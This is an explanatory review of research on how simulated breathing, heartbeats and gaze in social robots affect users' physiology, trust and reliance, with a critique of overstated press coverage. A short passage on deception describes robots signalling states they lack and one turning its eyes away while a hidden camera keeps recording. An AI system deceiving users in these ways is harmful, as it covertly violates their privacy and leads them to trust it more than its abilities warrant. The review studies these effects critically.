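# Simulated bodily and emotional cues in social robots and their effect on users' trust

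## What are simulated bodily cues, and when is trust miscalibrated?

NAO is a knee-high humanoid robot that researchers use in laboratories, schools and care homes. When it stands idle, its joints move slowly back and forth by a few degrees, so that it appears to breathe, though it has no lungs. In *Affective and Engagement Issues in the Conception and Assessment*, an exploratory study from 2017, Rouaix and colleagues used NAO in psychomotor therapy with nine people who had dementia. According to the review *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), the team programmed the robot to undulate slightly whenever it was not talking, to give the impression of breathing.

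NAO is a social robot, a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture, touch or expression. Its breathing is a simulated cue, meaning a display that would indicate a bodily or emotional state in a person or animal but comes from a machine without that state. A state-linked cue follows a real variable in the robot, such as battery charge or motor temperature. If NAO's shoulders sank as its battery ran down, the slump would be state-linked, although the robot would not feel tired. The two kinds of cue can look identical from across a room, and an observer would have to know the program to tell them apart.

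Researchers study these displays because people respond to them, and because a response that makes sense towards a person may be a mistake towards a robot. Whether it is a mistake depends on what the user concludes from the cue and how the robot actually performs.

### Four families of cue

Breathing and a heartbeat are clear signs that something is alive. In *Haptically Experienced Animacy Facilitates Emotion Regulation*, Vyas, Guta and colleagues (2026) built a furry, roughly spherical robot around a wooden ribcage, 24 centimetres across and weighing 800 grams. A servo motor moves the ribs by 1.5 centimetres nine times a minute, and a separate actuator in the left side of the ribcage taps out a two-part heartbeat 36 times a minute. Ten volunteers had first adjusted both rhythms by hand until the robot felt comforting to hold, and nine preferred the two together. A robot can also signal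 a bodily state through speech, and the review of robots in dementia care counts a robot's statement that it is hungry as a physiological cue.

Gaze and blinking suggest attention. A robot's head may turn because its cameras are tracking a face, but it may also turn at random. In Boston Dynamics' *Choreography moves reference*, a manual for programming the four-legged robot Spot, the idle settings include the average number of seconds before the robot looks somewhere else and the amount of Brownian motion (random drift) added to the point it looks at. A bystander could easily see that drift as curiosity. Blinks are also timed for the audience. *Nutty-based Robot Animation* (2019), a guide to animating robots, recommends placing them before or between shifts of gaze, and at the beginning or end of a dramatic expression, since a blink in the middle can spoil the emotion.

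Displays of effort and fatigue include straining, slowing down and slumping. *Robot Communication Via Motion* (2018) compares a robot's display of its own condition to the slumped shoulders of a tired person. Observers can also see effort that the designer did not intend. In *ELEGNT* (2025), a study of expressive movement in a robot without a humanlike body, the robot stretched its arm towards a note and then displayed a failure message. One participant said it "seemed to struggle", although this version of the robot made only the movements its task required.

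Displays of emotion use the face, the voice, posture and movement, and in some robots tears. They often also use cues from the other families. *Invisible Strings* (Lewis, Collins and colleagues, 2026) derives eight principles for robot design from books on puppetry, and three professional puppeteers reviewed the principles. One of the paper's examples is an anxious puppet that takes quick, shaky breaths. Another principle is that an audience always assumes a puppet has emotion, even when it keeps still. Users may therefore attribute emotion to a robot that was designed without it.

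### How programmers make a robot appear to breathe

The usual recipe is a small wave. *Nutty-based Robot Animation* recommends a soft sinusoidal motion of the body as part of a robot's idle or "keep-alive" behaviour, and Lewis and colleagues describe the same motion under the guideline "If the Robot is Alive, it is Breathing". In its simplest form, the angle of a joint at time *t* is

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 + A\sin(2\pi f t)$$

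where θ₀ is the joint's resting angle, *A* is how far it swings to either side, and *f* is the number of cycles per second. Nothing else about the robot enters the formula. A programmer picks *A* and *f*, and the wave runs until a command stops it.

The commercial robot NAO can simulate breathing. According to the *Idle* page in an older edition of its manual, a programmer can have the robot do nothing when it receives no commands, return to a reference posture, or play a breathing animation in a loop. The programmer can switch the animation on for the whole body or for the legs, arms or head, and can set its rate from 5 to 30 cycles a minute and its amplitude from 0 to 1. Even at amplitude 0, the joints still move by up to 5 degrees. The default is 12 cycles a minute, or one "breath" every five seconds, at amplitude 0.5.

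Fast, deep breathing would make NAO's breathing animation unstable, so the software limits the amplitude at higher rates. Every amplitude is available at 5 cycles a minute and only the smallest at 30, and the cap falls linearly between those rates. The largest amplitude at *b* cycles a minute is therefore (30 − *b*)/25. This gives 0.72 at the default rate of 12, which is above the default amplitude of 0.5, and 0.4 at 20 cycles a minute.

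A short sample program on the same page makes NAO stand up, breathe at the current setting for ten seconds, breathe at 30 cycles a minute for another ten, and then stop. One line of code produces this jump in breathing rate, which in a person would follow exertion or alarm.

In newer software, a background process chooses the rate and amplitude of NAO's breathing. Maxtronics' *Idle API*, part of the current documentation, lists the manual settings as deprecated since version 2.5. Maxtronics' *ALBackgroundMovement*, which describes the background process, says that breathing is on by default when the robot stands in one of its autonomous modes. If NAO sits, it returns to a stored posture instead. If it makes any other movement on command, the breathing stops until that movement is over, whereas a person breathes harder during physical work. An observer who sees NAO breathing can therefore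 infer that it is standing and has no other movement to carry out.

Vyas and colleagues chose their robot's breathing rhythm for its effect on the person holding it. In one condition, it breathed nine times a minute, with out-breaths longer than in-breaths in a ratio of five to three, because longer exhalation helps people calm down. In another, it breathed 20 times a minute to match an earlier study. The researchers set both rates for the experiment, so the slower breathing gave users no evidence that the robot was calm.

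People can learn a robot's battery level from its behaviour, a visual display or a simulated bodily cue. *Mining Energy-Related Practices in Robotics Software* (2021) describes a robot that returns to its docking station to recharge when its battery falls below a threshold. The robot is not displaying fatigue, but a bystander who knows the rule and sees it leave can correctly infer that its charge is low. *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) surveys visual overlays that show users a robot's battery level, temperature or wheel speed, partly so that robots do not run out of power during a task. A slump that deepened as the charge fell would convey the battery level through posture.

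A few displays fit neither label. In *Breathe with Me* (2025), a robotic arm rises and sinks slightly in time with a respiration signal, either live from a sensor on the user or recorded. With the live signal, the motion tracks the user's breathing rather than any state of the robot. Ommie, the robot in *Exploring robot-led activities between people living with dementia and family care partners*, expands and contracts with chimes to lead people through a breathing exercise in which they inhale for four seconds, hold for four, exhale for four and hold for four. This motion is an instruction, and users can follow it without believing anything about Ommie's internal state.

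Lewis and colleagues also suggest that a robot could simulate an inward breath just before picking up a box, so that a human partner can time their own movement. They knew of no research on breath as a coordination signal. Cue validity is how well a cue predicts what observers infer from it, and it can differ between inferences drawn from the same movement. If the robot made this gesture only before lifting, the gesture would have high validity for predicting a lift but none for inferring that the robot had lungs.

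### Trust, reliance and calibration

Robot researchers most often borrow their definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the autopilot fly or following a robot's advice. Beliefs influence the attitude, the attitude influences an intention, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still do the job by hand because switching the machine on takes too long, so a change in reliance does not by itself prove a change in trust.

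Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* that many sociologists use "trust" only when the partner could reciprocate or betray it. A robot can disappoint its user but cannot betray them in this sense, so a sociologist might conclude that robot researchers have been studying reliance instead. That objection concerns what to call the attitude. People still form expectations about robots and act on them, and those expectations can be wrong.

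*Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics* (Carli and Najjar, 2021) separates the user's trust from the robot's trustworthiness, which depends on factors such as competence. Calibration is the match between the two. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the robot's abilities and conduct warrant, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Both caused problems with automation long before social robots. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

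Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between more and less capable systems. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or to the machine as a whole. If every robot of a model displays the same cue, it could raise trust in the good and faulty units equally, which would not improve resolution. A breathing animation would not improve specificity either, because it would not help a user see that a robot navigates well but hears badly.

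Trust can also be divided by its grounds into cognitive trust, which rests on judged competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on felt closeness and care. The two are not sharply separate. Lee and See argue that trust is ultimately an affective response influenced by reasoning and rules of thumb, and that feeling shapes the reasoning more than the reverse. Bodily and emotional cues plausibly work on affective trust first, since a heartbeat is no evidence of skill. Affective trust is also harder to check. A researcher can check cognitive trust by counting the robot's errors, but no quantity in the robot corresponds to a user's sense that it cares. The nearest test is whether the robot and the company behind it treat the user as a caring party would, for instance by keeping a confidence.

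Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude, while tasks in which people can follow or ignore a robot's advice measure reliance. Some studies record self-disclosure, or sharing personal information, as a sign that people feel safe. In vignette studies, participants judge a written scenario instead of meeting a robot. For example, in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), 498 people recruited online each read one of three short stories about a robot. Such studies can show whether readers' trust is miscalibrated only if the story also states how well the robot performs.

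Many laboratory results have the same gap. Suppose that people rate a breathing robot 5.5 out of 7 for trust and a motionless one 4.8. The cue has raised trust, but the ratings do not show whether people now trust the robot more than it deserves or whether the cue corrected an unfair suspicion of machines. A researcher would also need to measure the robot's actual performance, preferably in the same units as trust. For example, the study could compare how many correct answers out of ten users expect with how many the robot gives.

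### An illustrative calculation

The numbers here are invented, to show how a cue can mislead. An observer meets a partner who may or may not be trustworthy and thinks the odds even. From life among people, the observer treats a certain cue, say a steady gaze, as three times likelier from a trustworthy partner than from an untrustworthy one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

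$$\frac{P(T \mid cue)}{P(U \mid cue)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(cue \mid T)}{P(cue \mid U)} = 1 \times 3 = 3$$

*T* stands for trustworthy and *U* for untrustworthy. Odds of three to one are equivalent to a probability of 75%. For example, if 50 of 100 people are trustworthy, and 30 of them and 10 of the others show the cue, then 30 of the 40 people who show it, or 75%, are trustworthy.

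In a second case, 100 robots replace the people. Again, 50 are trustworthy, but all 100 show the cue regardless of their state. Trustworthy and untrustworthy robots are equally likely to show it, so the ratio is 1 and the correct belief stays at 50%. An observer who applies the ratio learned from people arrives at 75% and overtrusts by 25 percentage points.

The rise in trust does not by itself reveal the error, though. Suppose 80 of the 100 robots are trustworthy and the observer still starts at even odds. The cue again moves the observer from 50% to 75%, which reduces undertrust from 30 points to 5. This improvement is luck, since the observer would have made the same move if only 20 of the robots deserved trust. A cue with no validity can bring trust closer to the truth on average, but it cannot help anyone tell a good robot from a bad one.

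A state-linked cue can do that, within limits. If nine in ten robots slump when their batteries are nearly empty and one in ten slumps when its battery is full, the slump has a likelihood ratio of nine for the inference that the robot will soon stop. Its ratio may well be one for the inference that the robot's advice is sound.

The calculation assumes that observers give a machine's cue the same weight as a person's. Some people will discount it, and experiments are needed to find out by how much. Research on older technology gives some reason to expect that they will not discount it entirely. Lee and See collected evidence that trust in an interface often depends on surface features with no obvious link to the system's capabilities. In one of their examples, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. They advised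 designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

### Three kinds of deception

A cue that leads people to a false belief raises the question of deception. The terms in common use come from the philosopher John Danaher. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, an article from 2020, distinguishes them by what the misleading signal is about:

- External state deception: a robot misrepresents something in the world outside itself, as when a diagnostic robot gives a patient a false picture of their health.
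- Superficial state deception: a robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks.
- Hidden state deception: a robot conceals a capacity or inner state that it has.

Philosophers dispute whether simulated breathing is deception, but if it is, it counts as superficial state deception. A related term, dishonest anthropomorphism, covers humanlike design that leads people to false beliefs about what a robot can do or is doing. Eyes can create either kind of false belief. Eyes painted on a robot that has no camera suggest that it can see. In an example that Danaher takes from earlier work on privacy, a robot turns its eyes away from the user while a hidden camera keeps recording.

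## What does simulated breathing do to people?

A person who holds a small furry robot can feel its ribcage move without looking. Two experiments at the University of British Columbia used this to study breathing separately from a robot's other cues, and both measured people's heart rates.

### Stroking a robot that breathes

The Haptic Creature is a robot about the size of a large cat. It weighs 2.5 kilograms and has fur, touch sensors, ears that can stiffen and a ribcage that moves. *Design and Evaluation of a Touch-Centered Calming Interaction with a Social Robot* (Sefidgar, MacLean and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that used only the ribcage. Thirty-eight women aged 19 to 45 first sat without the robot for a baseline measurement. Each then stroked the robot on her lap for 75 seconds while it breathed and 75 seconds while it was switched off, and the researchers varied the order.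 The robot breathed 20 times a minute and did not react to touch. A rigid sheet hid it from view and ear covers muffled its motor, so the women could notice the breathing only through their hands.

| Average | Sitting alone | Stroking, robot off | Stroking, robot breathing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 72.31 | 75.06 | 73.82 |
| Breathing rate (breaths per minute) | 15.76 | 18.59 | 18.05 |
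| Anxiety (6 to 24) | 9.82 | 10.37 | 9.18 |
| Happiness (1 to 9) | 5.53 | 5.55 | 6.63 |

All four differences between the last two columns were statistically significant, even at the strict threshold the team set because it ran seven tests. The effects on heart rate, breathing and anxiety were medium-sized, with a Cohen's *d* (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) of 0.54, 0.49 and 0.56 respectively. For happiness, it was 0.79. The heart-rate estimate is imprecise, though, with an average difference of 1.24 beats a minute and a confidence interval from 0.02 to 2.47.

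Stroking a robot takes some effort, and the women's heart rates rose above their resting level, measured without a robot, in both trials. The rise was 2.75 beats a minute with the robot off and 1.50 with it breathing. With the breathing robot, however, their anxiety fell below the baseline on a questionnaire that asked how calm, tense, upset, relaxed, content and worried they felt. Their average rating on a separate scale from calm to excited moved slightly towards excited, but neither that change nor the change in skin conductance was significant.

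These women were unusually fond of pets, and none was frightened at the start. Each also felt the robot both moving and still, so a participant could have guessed which version the researchers expected to be soothing and answered accordingly.

### Holding a robot during a frightening film

Witkower, Cang and colleagues (2026), in *Human psychophysiology is influenced by physical touch with a “breathing” robot*, made such guessing harder by giving each participant only one version of the robot. The robot was plush and the size of a small house cat. A motor made it breathe out by pulling a fishing line threaded through its flexible plastic ribs, and breathe in by slackening the line.

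*From Devices to Data and Back Again* (Cang, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. The team analysed data from 103 undergraduates, 73% of them women. The students hugged the robot to their chests, with a pulse sensor on one finger and headphones over their ears. They first watched a snail cross a plank, then an 84-second clip from the horror film *The Shining* that earlier research had shown to cause fear. One group's robot kept still throughout. Another group's breathed 14 times a minute, about the rate of a person at rest. The third group's started at the same rate and sped up to 30 breaths a minute during the horror clip, to imitate hyperventilation.

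The main analysis compared heart rates in the 20 seconds before and the 20 seconds after the clip. The table gives the change in standardised units, with further results from the online supplement to *Human psychophysiology is influenced by physical touch with a “breathing” robot*.

| Robot's breathing | Change in heart rate | Heart rate after the clip, adjusted for the rate before | Rating of the robot as "afraid" | Agreement that it "did not feel anything" |
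|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | +0.31 | 87.31 | 5.57 | 3.05 |
| None | +0.09 | 83.95 | 2.91 | 4.85 |
| Steady | +0.07 (not significant) | 84.63 | 2.94 | 5.79 |

(The supplement describes the ratings as running from 1 to 5, which an average of 5.57 rules out. The scale was presumably longer.)

Heart rate rose significantly more with the fast-breathing robot than with the others, by an adjusted 2.7 beats per minute compared with the steady-breathing robot and 3.4 compared with the still one. The result held when the researchers adjusted for gender or for each person's starting heart rate, and when they left out the 24 students who had recognised the film.

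The statistics probably overstate how certain this is. The tests have about 5,500 degrees of freedom, which reflects individual heartbeats, although only 103 people took part. As Cang describes it, the model allows each person a different average heart rate but not a different response to the film. It would therefore treat heartbeats from the same student as independent evidence of how students react, even though they are related.

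A faster heart rate also doesn't necessarily mean fear. The students rated their own fear up to five minutes after the session, and the three groups did not differ. Their heart rates had returned to baseline by then, so any extra fear may have faded too. The only difference in mood was that the group with the fast-breathing robot reported less positive feeling than the group with the still robot. The version in Cang's thesis was titled "Catching Fear from a Non-Living, Artificially Breathing Organism", but the abstract of the published paper refers to physiological arousal, which fits the data better. The University of Amsterdam, where Witkower works, still announced that people can "catch" fear from robots.

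The plush-robot experiment also lacked a group that held a fast-breathing robot without watching a frightening film, and a group that held a robot that moved just as vigorously in some other way. *The Social Life of Industrial Arms* (2025), a study of expressive robot arms, treats the energy of a robot's movement as a separate variable. Comparing breathing with equally vigorous movement in the plush-robot experiment would show whether students responded to breathing in particular or to a lively object pressed against their chests.

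### Did steady breathing lower heart rate?

Some press accounts give the impression that the robot's calm breathing lowered people's heart rates. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists show humans can “catch” fear from a breathing robot*, quotes Witkower as saying that calm breathing "reduced heart rate", but the same article reports only that heart rate did not rise significantly in that group. Scientific American's *Humans ‘catch’ fear from robots that breathe like they’re scared* mentions slower heart rates with the steadily breathing robot but adds that the difference was not significant.

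The tests show no reduction in heart rate. The steady-breathing group's heart rate rose slightly over the clip, and the rise just missed significance (*p* = 0.06). The change was also indistinguishable from the still group's (*p* = 0.66). In a further model that the researchers added after a reviewer's comment, the steady group's heart rate after the clip was 0.68 beats a minute higher than the still group's. The difference was significant in that model, but it is too small, and the analysis too dependent on counting heartbeats, to support a claim in either direction.

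The idea of a reduction seems to come from a graph in Cang's thesis, which plots smoothed heart rate over the whole session, including the clip. The curves for the steady and still groups separate, which the thesis describes as consistent with a calming effect. But each group had only about 34 people, and a lasting gap between the curves could equally mean that the groups' heart rates differed from the start.

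Sefidgar and colleagues did find that participants' heart rates were slower when the robot breathed steadily than when it stayed still. Their participants were stroking the robot and did not watch a horror film, so the two results do not contradict each other. It is still unclear whether a calmly breathing robot can soothe someone who is already frightened.

### Robot arms that appear to breathe

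In announcing a study of how motion makes robots seem alive, the University of Electro-Communications (2026) distinguishes changes in volume, which occur in breathing and in a peacock's courtship display, from movement at the joints and stretching along the body's axis. The plush robots change volume, but a rigid industrial arm can only suggest breathing by moving its joints. A person working beside the arm sees this movement rather than feeling it.

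In *Designing Social Cues for Collaborative Robots* (2020), Terzioğlu, Mutlu and Şahin added simulated breathing to a collaborative robot, an arm with a gripper that handles objects alongside human workers. They applied three principles from character animation. Breathing was the "secondary action", a small movement that accompanies the main one. For "appeal", they gave the arm a gaze and an animal-like posture, with a head on a neck. For "arcs", they smoothed its movement paths. The changes had minimal impact on the arm's function and performance.

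In the first of two user studies, breathing improved most measures of how people perceived the robot arm, while the other factors interacted in more complicated ways. In the second, gaze cues alone could make the arm seem more likeable and sociable. *Breathe with Me*, which reviews this work, lists intelligence, animacy (how alive a robot seems), social presence and likeability among the perceptions that breathing improved.

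Intelligence is the item on that list closest to competence, which makes its higher rating worrying. The breathing motion did not make the arm better at handling objects, so if coworkers thought the livelier arm was cleverer and supervised it less closely as a result, they would be overtrusting it. The higher rating does not show that they would supervise it less.

### Breathing in time with the user

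A robot's simulated breathing can also follow the breathing of the person using it. In *Breathe with Me*, 26 people used a game controller to operate a robot arm that rose and sank with a breathing signal. The signal came from the participant's own breathing in one condition and from recordings of other people breathing at rest in the other. Participants watched the arm for a minute, then used it to trace a shape in the air, make gestures and give a high-five.

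Synchrony made the arm feel slightly more like part of the user's own body. On scales from 1 to 7, the average rose from 2.12 to 2.59 on one questionnaire and from 1.80 to 2.16 on another. Both effect sizes were about 0.6. All four averages are well below the midpoint, so most people did not feel that the arm was theirs. Ratings of the robot's safety and animacy did not change significantly, nor did people's confidence in their ability to work with it. Fourteen participants preferred the synchronised arm and nine preferred the other.

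Because the arm breathed in both conditions, the experiment cannot show what breathing itself adds. It tested whether using the user's own breathing rhythm makes a difference, and found no sign that it does for animacy or safety.

The same paper describes a 2024 study in which Borgstedt and colleagues had a robot vibrate with a recorded pulse set to each person's resting heart rate. The pulse did not track people's heart rates in real time, but it made the robot seem more present and lifelike and helped people regulate their emotions. Other robots are designed to lead the user. Some huggable ones sense a person's breathing and are meant to slow it, and some match the person's rhythm first and then gradually slow down.

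### Why people respond to breathing they know is artificial

The students in Witkower's experiment had held and examined the robot before the videos began, and nothing suggests that they mistook it for an animal. Those whose robot breathed steadily tended to agree that it felt nothing. Those whose robot breathed fast agreed less, so rapid breathing affected what people said about the robot's feelings. But a person can call a robot "afraid", just as they might call a cartoon character afraid, without believing that it has lungs or a mind.

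Heart rate does not depend on settling that question, because the autonomic nervous system speeds up or slows down the heart largely without deliberate control. Similarly, the students in the same experiment reported more fear during *The Shining* than during the snail video, although they were sitting safely in a laboratory watching actors.

Simulated breathing may affect people's heart rate by leading them to unconsciously match their breathing to the robot's. The Haptic Creature results count against this, at least for slow breathing. The women's breathing slowed from 18.6 to 18.1 breaths a minute, which took it further from the robot's 20. Witkower and colleagues did not measure breathing, so their students' breathing may have sped up along with the robot's. Eric Vanman, a psychologist at the University of Queensland commenting for Scientific American, said he would like future studies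 to check this.

Sefidgar and colleagues prefer an explanation from classical conditioning. People who have often sat with a relaxed cat or dog learn to associate the slow, regular movement under their hand with pleasure and comfort, and eventually the movement alone can bring back the feeling. Knowing that a motor produces the movement does not undo this learning. If this explanation is right, people who dislike animals or have never kept one should respond less. The experiment could not test that because nearly all the participants liked pets.

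Fast breathing could similarly work as a learned sign of danger. Cang's thesis points out that frightened people tend to look at the threat rather than at each other, which would make touch a useful way to notice a companion's alarm.

Sefidgar and colleagues cite older studies in which stroking a live animal lowered people's heart rate and blood pressure after mild stress, while patting a toy with a similar feel did not. Animals differ from toys in warmth and movement as well as in being alive. The Haptic Creature affected people differently when it breathed than when its power was off, though it was not alive in either case, so movement can account for at least part of the difference between animals and toys.

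These explanations concern people who know what they are holding, which researchers cannot assume of people with dementia who receive breathing robot pets.

### Liking a robot and trusting it to do a job

None of these results shows that breathing makes people trust a robot's competence. The plush robots had no task that students could rely on them to do well. Feeling calmer with a robot might increase affective trust, but heart rate and anxiety scores don't measure it.

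Robot arms offer a better test because they can succeed or fail at a task. Özcan (2021), in *Trust Attribution in Collaborative Robots*, a master's thesis that Şahin supervised, studied trust during assembly work with an arm in a virtual setting. The cues included gazing and nodding, tilting and shaking the "head", but not breathing. A comparable experiment on breathing would need to vary the arm's error rate and its breathing independently, to test whether breathing alone changed how many errors people expected.

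## How does a robot's gaze affect people's decisions?

Unlike breathing, gaze has a direction, so it can give people useful information, such as which box a coworker is about to pick up. People also behave differently when they feel watched, whether or not the watcher's eyes tell them anything useful. Experiments on robot gaze have found both effects. These experiments also measure something closer to trust than most experiments on breathing do, because several recorded whether people took a robot's advice or predicted its next move.

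### How robots imitate human gaze

*Social Eye Gaze in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2017 review by Admoni and Scassellati, defines the main forms of gaze. Mutual gaze is eye contact. Referential gaze is a look at an object or place, sometimes while the speaker names it. In joint attention, two people typically make eye contact, look at the same object and then look back at each other to confirm that they share attention. Gaze aversion is looking away from the partner's face, which can suggest that someone is thinking.

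An eye needs a separate small, powerful motor for each direction it can turn, so many designers leave out eye movement. NAO has fixed eyes and turns its whole head instead. Kismet, an expressive robot from the late 1990s, could turn each eye separately. Other robots show eyes on a screen or have a face projected onto a translucent mask from behind.

When researchers write that a robot "looks" at someone, they mean only that its head or eyes point toward that person, whether or not the movement also aims a camera.

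### Advice from a robot that faces the player

In *Robot Pressure*, Stanton and Stevens (2014) tested whether a robot's gaze makes people more willing to accept its opinion. Fifty-nine first-year psychology students, 51 of them women, played a computer version of the shell game with a NAO robot sitting beside them. An object disappeared under one of three cups, the cups changed places for four seconds at one of four speeds, and the robot asked the student where the object was. As it asked, the robot turned its head towards the student in a random half of the 48 rounds and faced the monitor in the rest.

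The researchers varied two other movements between students. NAO either kept still or swayed between two similar poses as if breathing, and its head either stayed in place during the shuffle or appeared to follow a cup. The students thought they were helping to test the robot's vision, but a hidden operator was controlling NAO, and its head movements had nothing to do with seeing the cups.

NAO offered an unrequested opinion in 16 rounds. In eight, it agreed if the student was right and suggested the correct cup if the student was wrong. In the other eight, it asked "Are you sure?" and suggested a wrong cup. The student then gave a final answer. Stanton and Stevens counted how often students switched to NAO's answer and called this trust, although in Lee and See's terms it is reliance.

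| | Slowest cups | Fastest cups |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to NAO's answer | 16.4% | 32.3% |
| Asked NAO for help | 9.9% | 25.0% |
| Effect of gaze on switching | Less likely | More likely |
| Effect of gaze on accuracy of first answer | Little | Lower |
| Time saved when NAO faced the student | 0.2 seconds | 0.74 seconds |

The researchers predicted that gaze would make students switch more often at every speed, but it did so only at the highest speed and made them switch less often at the other three. The researchers suggest that students saw a request to change an easy answer as unreasonable, since research on people has found that eye contact lowers compliance with unreasonable requests and raises it with reasonable ones.

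Stanton and Stevens propose an audience effect to explain the changes in accuracy and response speed. People tend to do easy tasks better and hard tasks worse when someone is watching. NAO turned its head only after the cups had stopped, so it could not have distracted students from the shuffle. The gaze must have affected how they answered, and their faster replies suggest that they felt hurried. When the cups moved fastest, gaze made students' own first answers less accurate and also made them more willing to adopt the robot's.

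The finding about switching is fragile. Its *p*-value was 0.039, and each student received only eight wrong suggestions, about one for each combination of the four speeds and two gaze conditions. Speed was also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since students did better with the fastest cups than with the second-fastest, the speed at which gaze reduced switching. The usual summary, that gaze raises trust on hard decisions and lowers it on easy ones, therefore fits the speed of the cups better than the students' error rates.

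Gaze also had a mixed effect on requests for help, increasing them at the second-highest speed and reducing them at the second-lowest. After regrouping the rounds by how often students got them right, the researchers found that students asked for help more often overall when NAO faced them.

Simulated breathing had no significant effect on any of these choices, although many students noticed it. This makes the higher intelligence ratings for breathing robot arms somewhat less worrying, because people here could act on a robot's opinion and breathing did not make them do so more often. But with 59 people split between breathing and still versions, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Following the cups with its head did not help NAO either, but many students were watching the screen and did not see the movement.

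### Staring, and a difference between women and men

Stanton and Stevens used the shell game again in *Don't stare at me* (2017), but this time each participant saw only one kind of gaze. NAO looked away throughout, stared constantly, or looked at the participant only when it disagreed with their answer, which the researchers called situational gaze. They expected situational gaze to persuade best, since people associate constant staring with threat and averted eyes with lying.

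Situational gaze did no better than averted gaze. However, women were least likely to accept the opinion of a robot that stared at them, which the researchers had not predicted. In Western Sydney University's press release *Women; they just don't trust robots* (2017), Stanton said that women became noticeably uncomfortable under constant gaze and kept their original answers, while frequent gaze appeared to have no effect on men.

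The headline goes far beyond what the experiment found. The robot's staring made the women reluctant, and they were less reluctant when the same robot used a different pattern of gaze. The researchers had not predicted a gender difference, so it needs a separate test before designers rely on it. The difference still suggests caution about the 2014 results, which came mostly from women.

Refusing a robot's advice does not necessarily show too little trust, either. If NAO's suggestion was wrong, the women who kept their answers made the better decision.

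### Did the shell-game experiments measure calibration?

In the 2014 study, NAO helped in eight rounds and hindered in eight. Every student received the same mixture. Students weren't told after each round whether the answer was right, and they saw their score only once every 12 rounds, so they had little chance to work out how good NAO's advice was, with or without gaze.

The advice was worse than an even split between helping and hindering suggests. If a student answers six of the eight helping rounds correctly, NAO agrees with those six answers and corrects the other two. It also wrongly contradicts the student in all eight hindering rounds, so only two of its ten unrequested disagreements are right. Even if the student got every helping round wrong, only half of NAO's disagreements would be right.

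On easy rounds, almost any switch was probably a mistake. Participants in the 2017 experiment answered 93.9% of easy rounds correctly. If the 2014 students did about as well, NAO had few errors to correct, and switching in 16.4% of cases would be overtrust. However, Stanton and Stevens did not report switches to right and wrong answers separately, so their results show how gaze changed reliance but not whether it improved or worsened calibration.

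The 2017 experiment does not measure calibration either, because it compared kinds of gaze rather than levels of accuracy. NAO always gave the correct answer on easy rounds, but the researchers excluded those rounds from the analysis because the robot rarely had reason to disagree.

### Brief glances that revealed a robot's choice

In a 2009 experiment, a robot's gaze gave people useful clues in a guessing game. Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues, in *Nonverbal Leakage in Robots*, had 26 university students in Japan play with either Geminoid, a robot that closely resembles a man, or Robovie, which has simple, stylised features. The robot "picked" one of 14 household items on a table, and the student tried to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions.

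The researchers first filmed people playing the game with each other. Players often glanced at the item they had picked just before answering a question, apparently to check the answer while trying to hide where they were looking. The robot copied this habit in half of the eight rounds, glancing twice at its chosen item early in the game for 400 milliseconds each time. In the other rounds, it paused for the same length of time without glancing, so that the delay alone could not reveal its choice.

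Students needed significantly fewer questions and less time when the robot glanced, although nobody had told them to watch its eyes. The glances were meant to look accidental, but they were state-linked cues, because the item stored as the robot's choice determined where it looked.

A follow-up with 12 other people shows how much information such a glance can carry. They tried to judge which of the 14 items Geminoid, Robovie or a human was looking at. They were right 39.6% of the time for Geminoid, 31.9% for Robovie and 37.5% for the human, differences small enough to be chance. Random guessing would succeed 7.1% of the time. Suppose that a student thinks Geminoid glanced at the cup, and that mistakes fall evenly on the other 13 items. The likelihood ratio for the cup is then

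$$\frac{P(\text{seems to look at cup} \mid \text{picked cup})}{P(\text{seems to look at cup} \mid \text{picked another item})} = \frac{0.396}{0.604/13} \approx 8.5$$

The glance raises the probability that the cup is the right answer from 7% to about 40%. The robot's glance was always accurate in these rounds, so the remaining doubt comes from how hard it was to read. In the game itself, the students were not expecting a glance, so they would probably have read it less well.

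Mutlu and colleagues found that the glances significantly shortened the game with Geminoid but not with Robovie, and suggest that a humanlike face makes such cues easier to interpret. That comparison is weak because there were only about 13 people per robot, and a result that just reached significance (*p* = 0.05) for one robot but not the other does not show that the robots differed. Fewer students reported noticing Geminoid's glances than Robovie's, and those who noticed did not perform better, so people may have used the cue without realizing it. The glances helped pet owners but made no difference to everyone else, which the researchers attribute to pet owners' practice in reading animals.

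### What happens when a robot's eyes mislead

A factory robot could use the same kind of cue to show a coworker where its arm will go. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025) tested this with Sawyer, an industrial arm with a screen above it. Forty-two people, mostly students, tried to predict which of six coloured squares the arm would reach for. One group saw simple drawn eyes on the screen, another saw arrows, and a third saw neither. The eyes or arrows turned to the correct square one second before the arm moved.

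The robot's eyes led people to look at the correct square sooner, after 2.87 seconds on average compared with 3.30 seconds in the group without cues. But people who saw the eyes did not select the square significantly faster. Some found it hard to tell whether the eyes pointed to the front or the back row and waited for the arm to confirm. Eleven of the 14 people in the group with eyes said they never used them or used them only sometimes.

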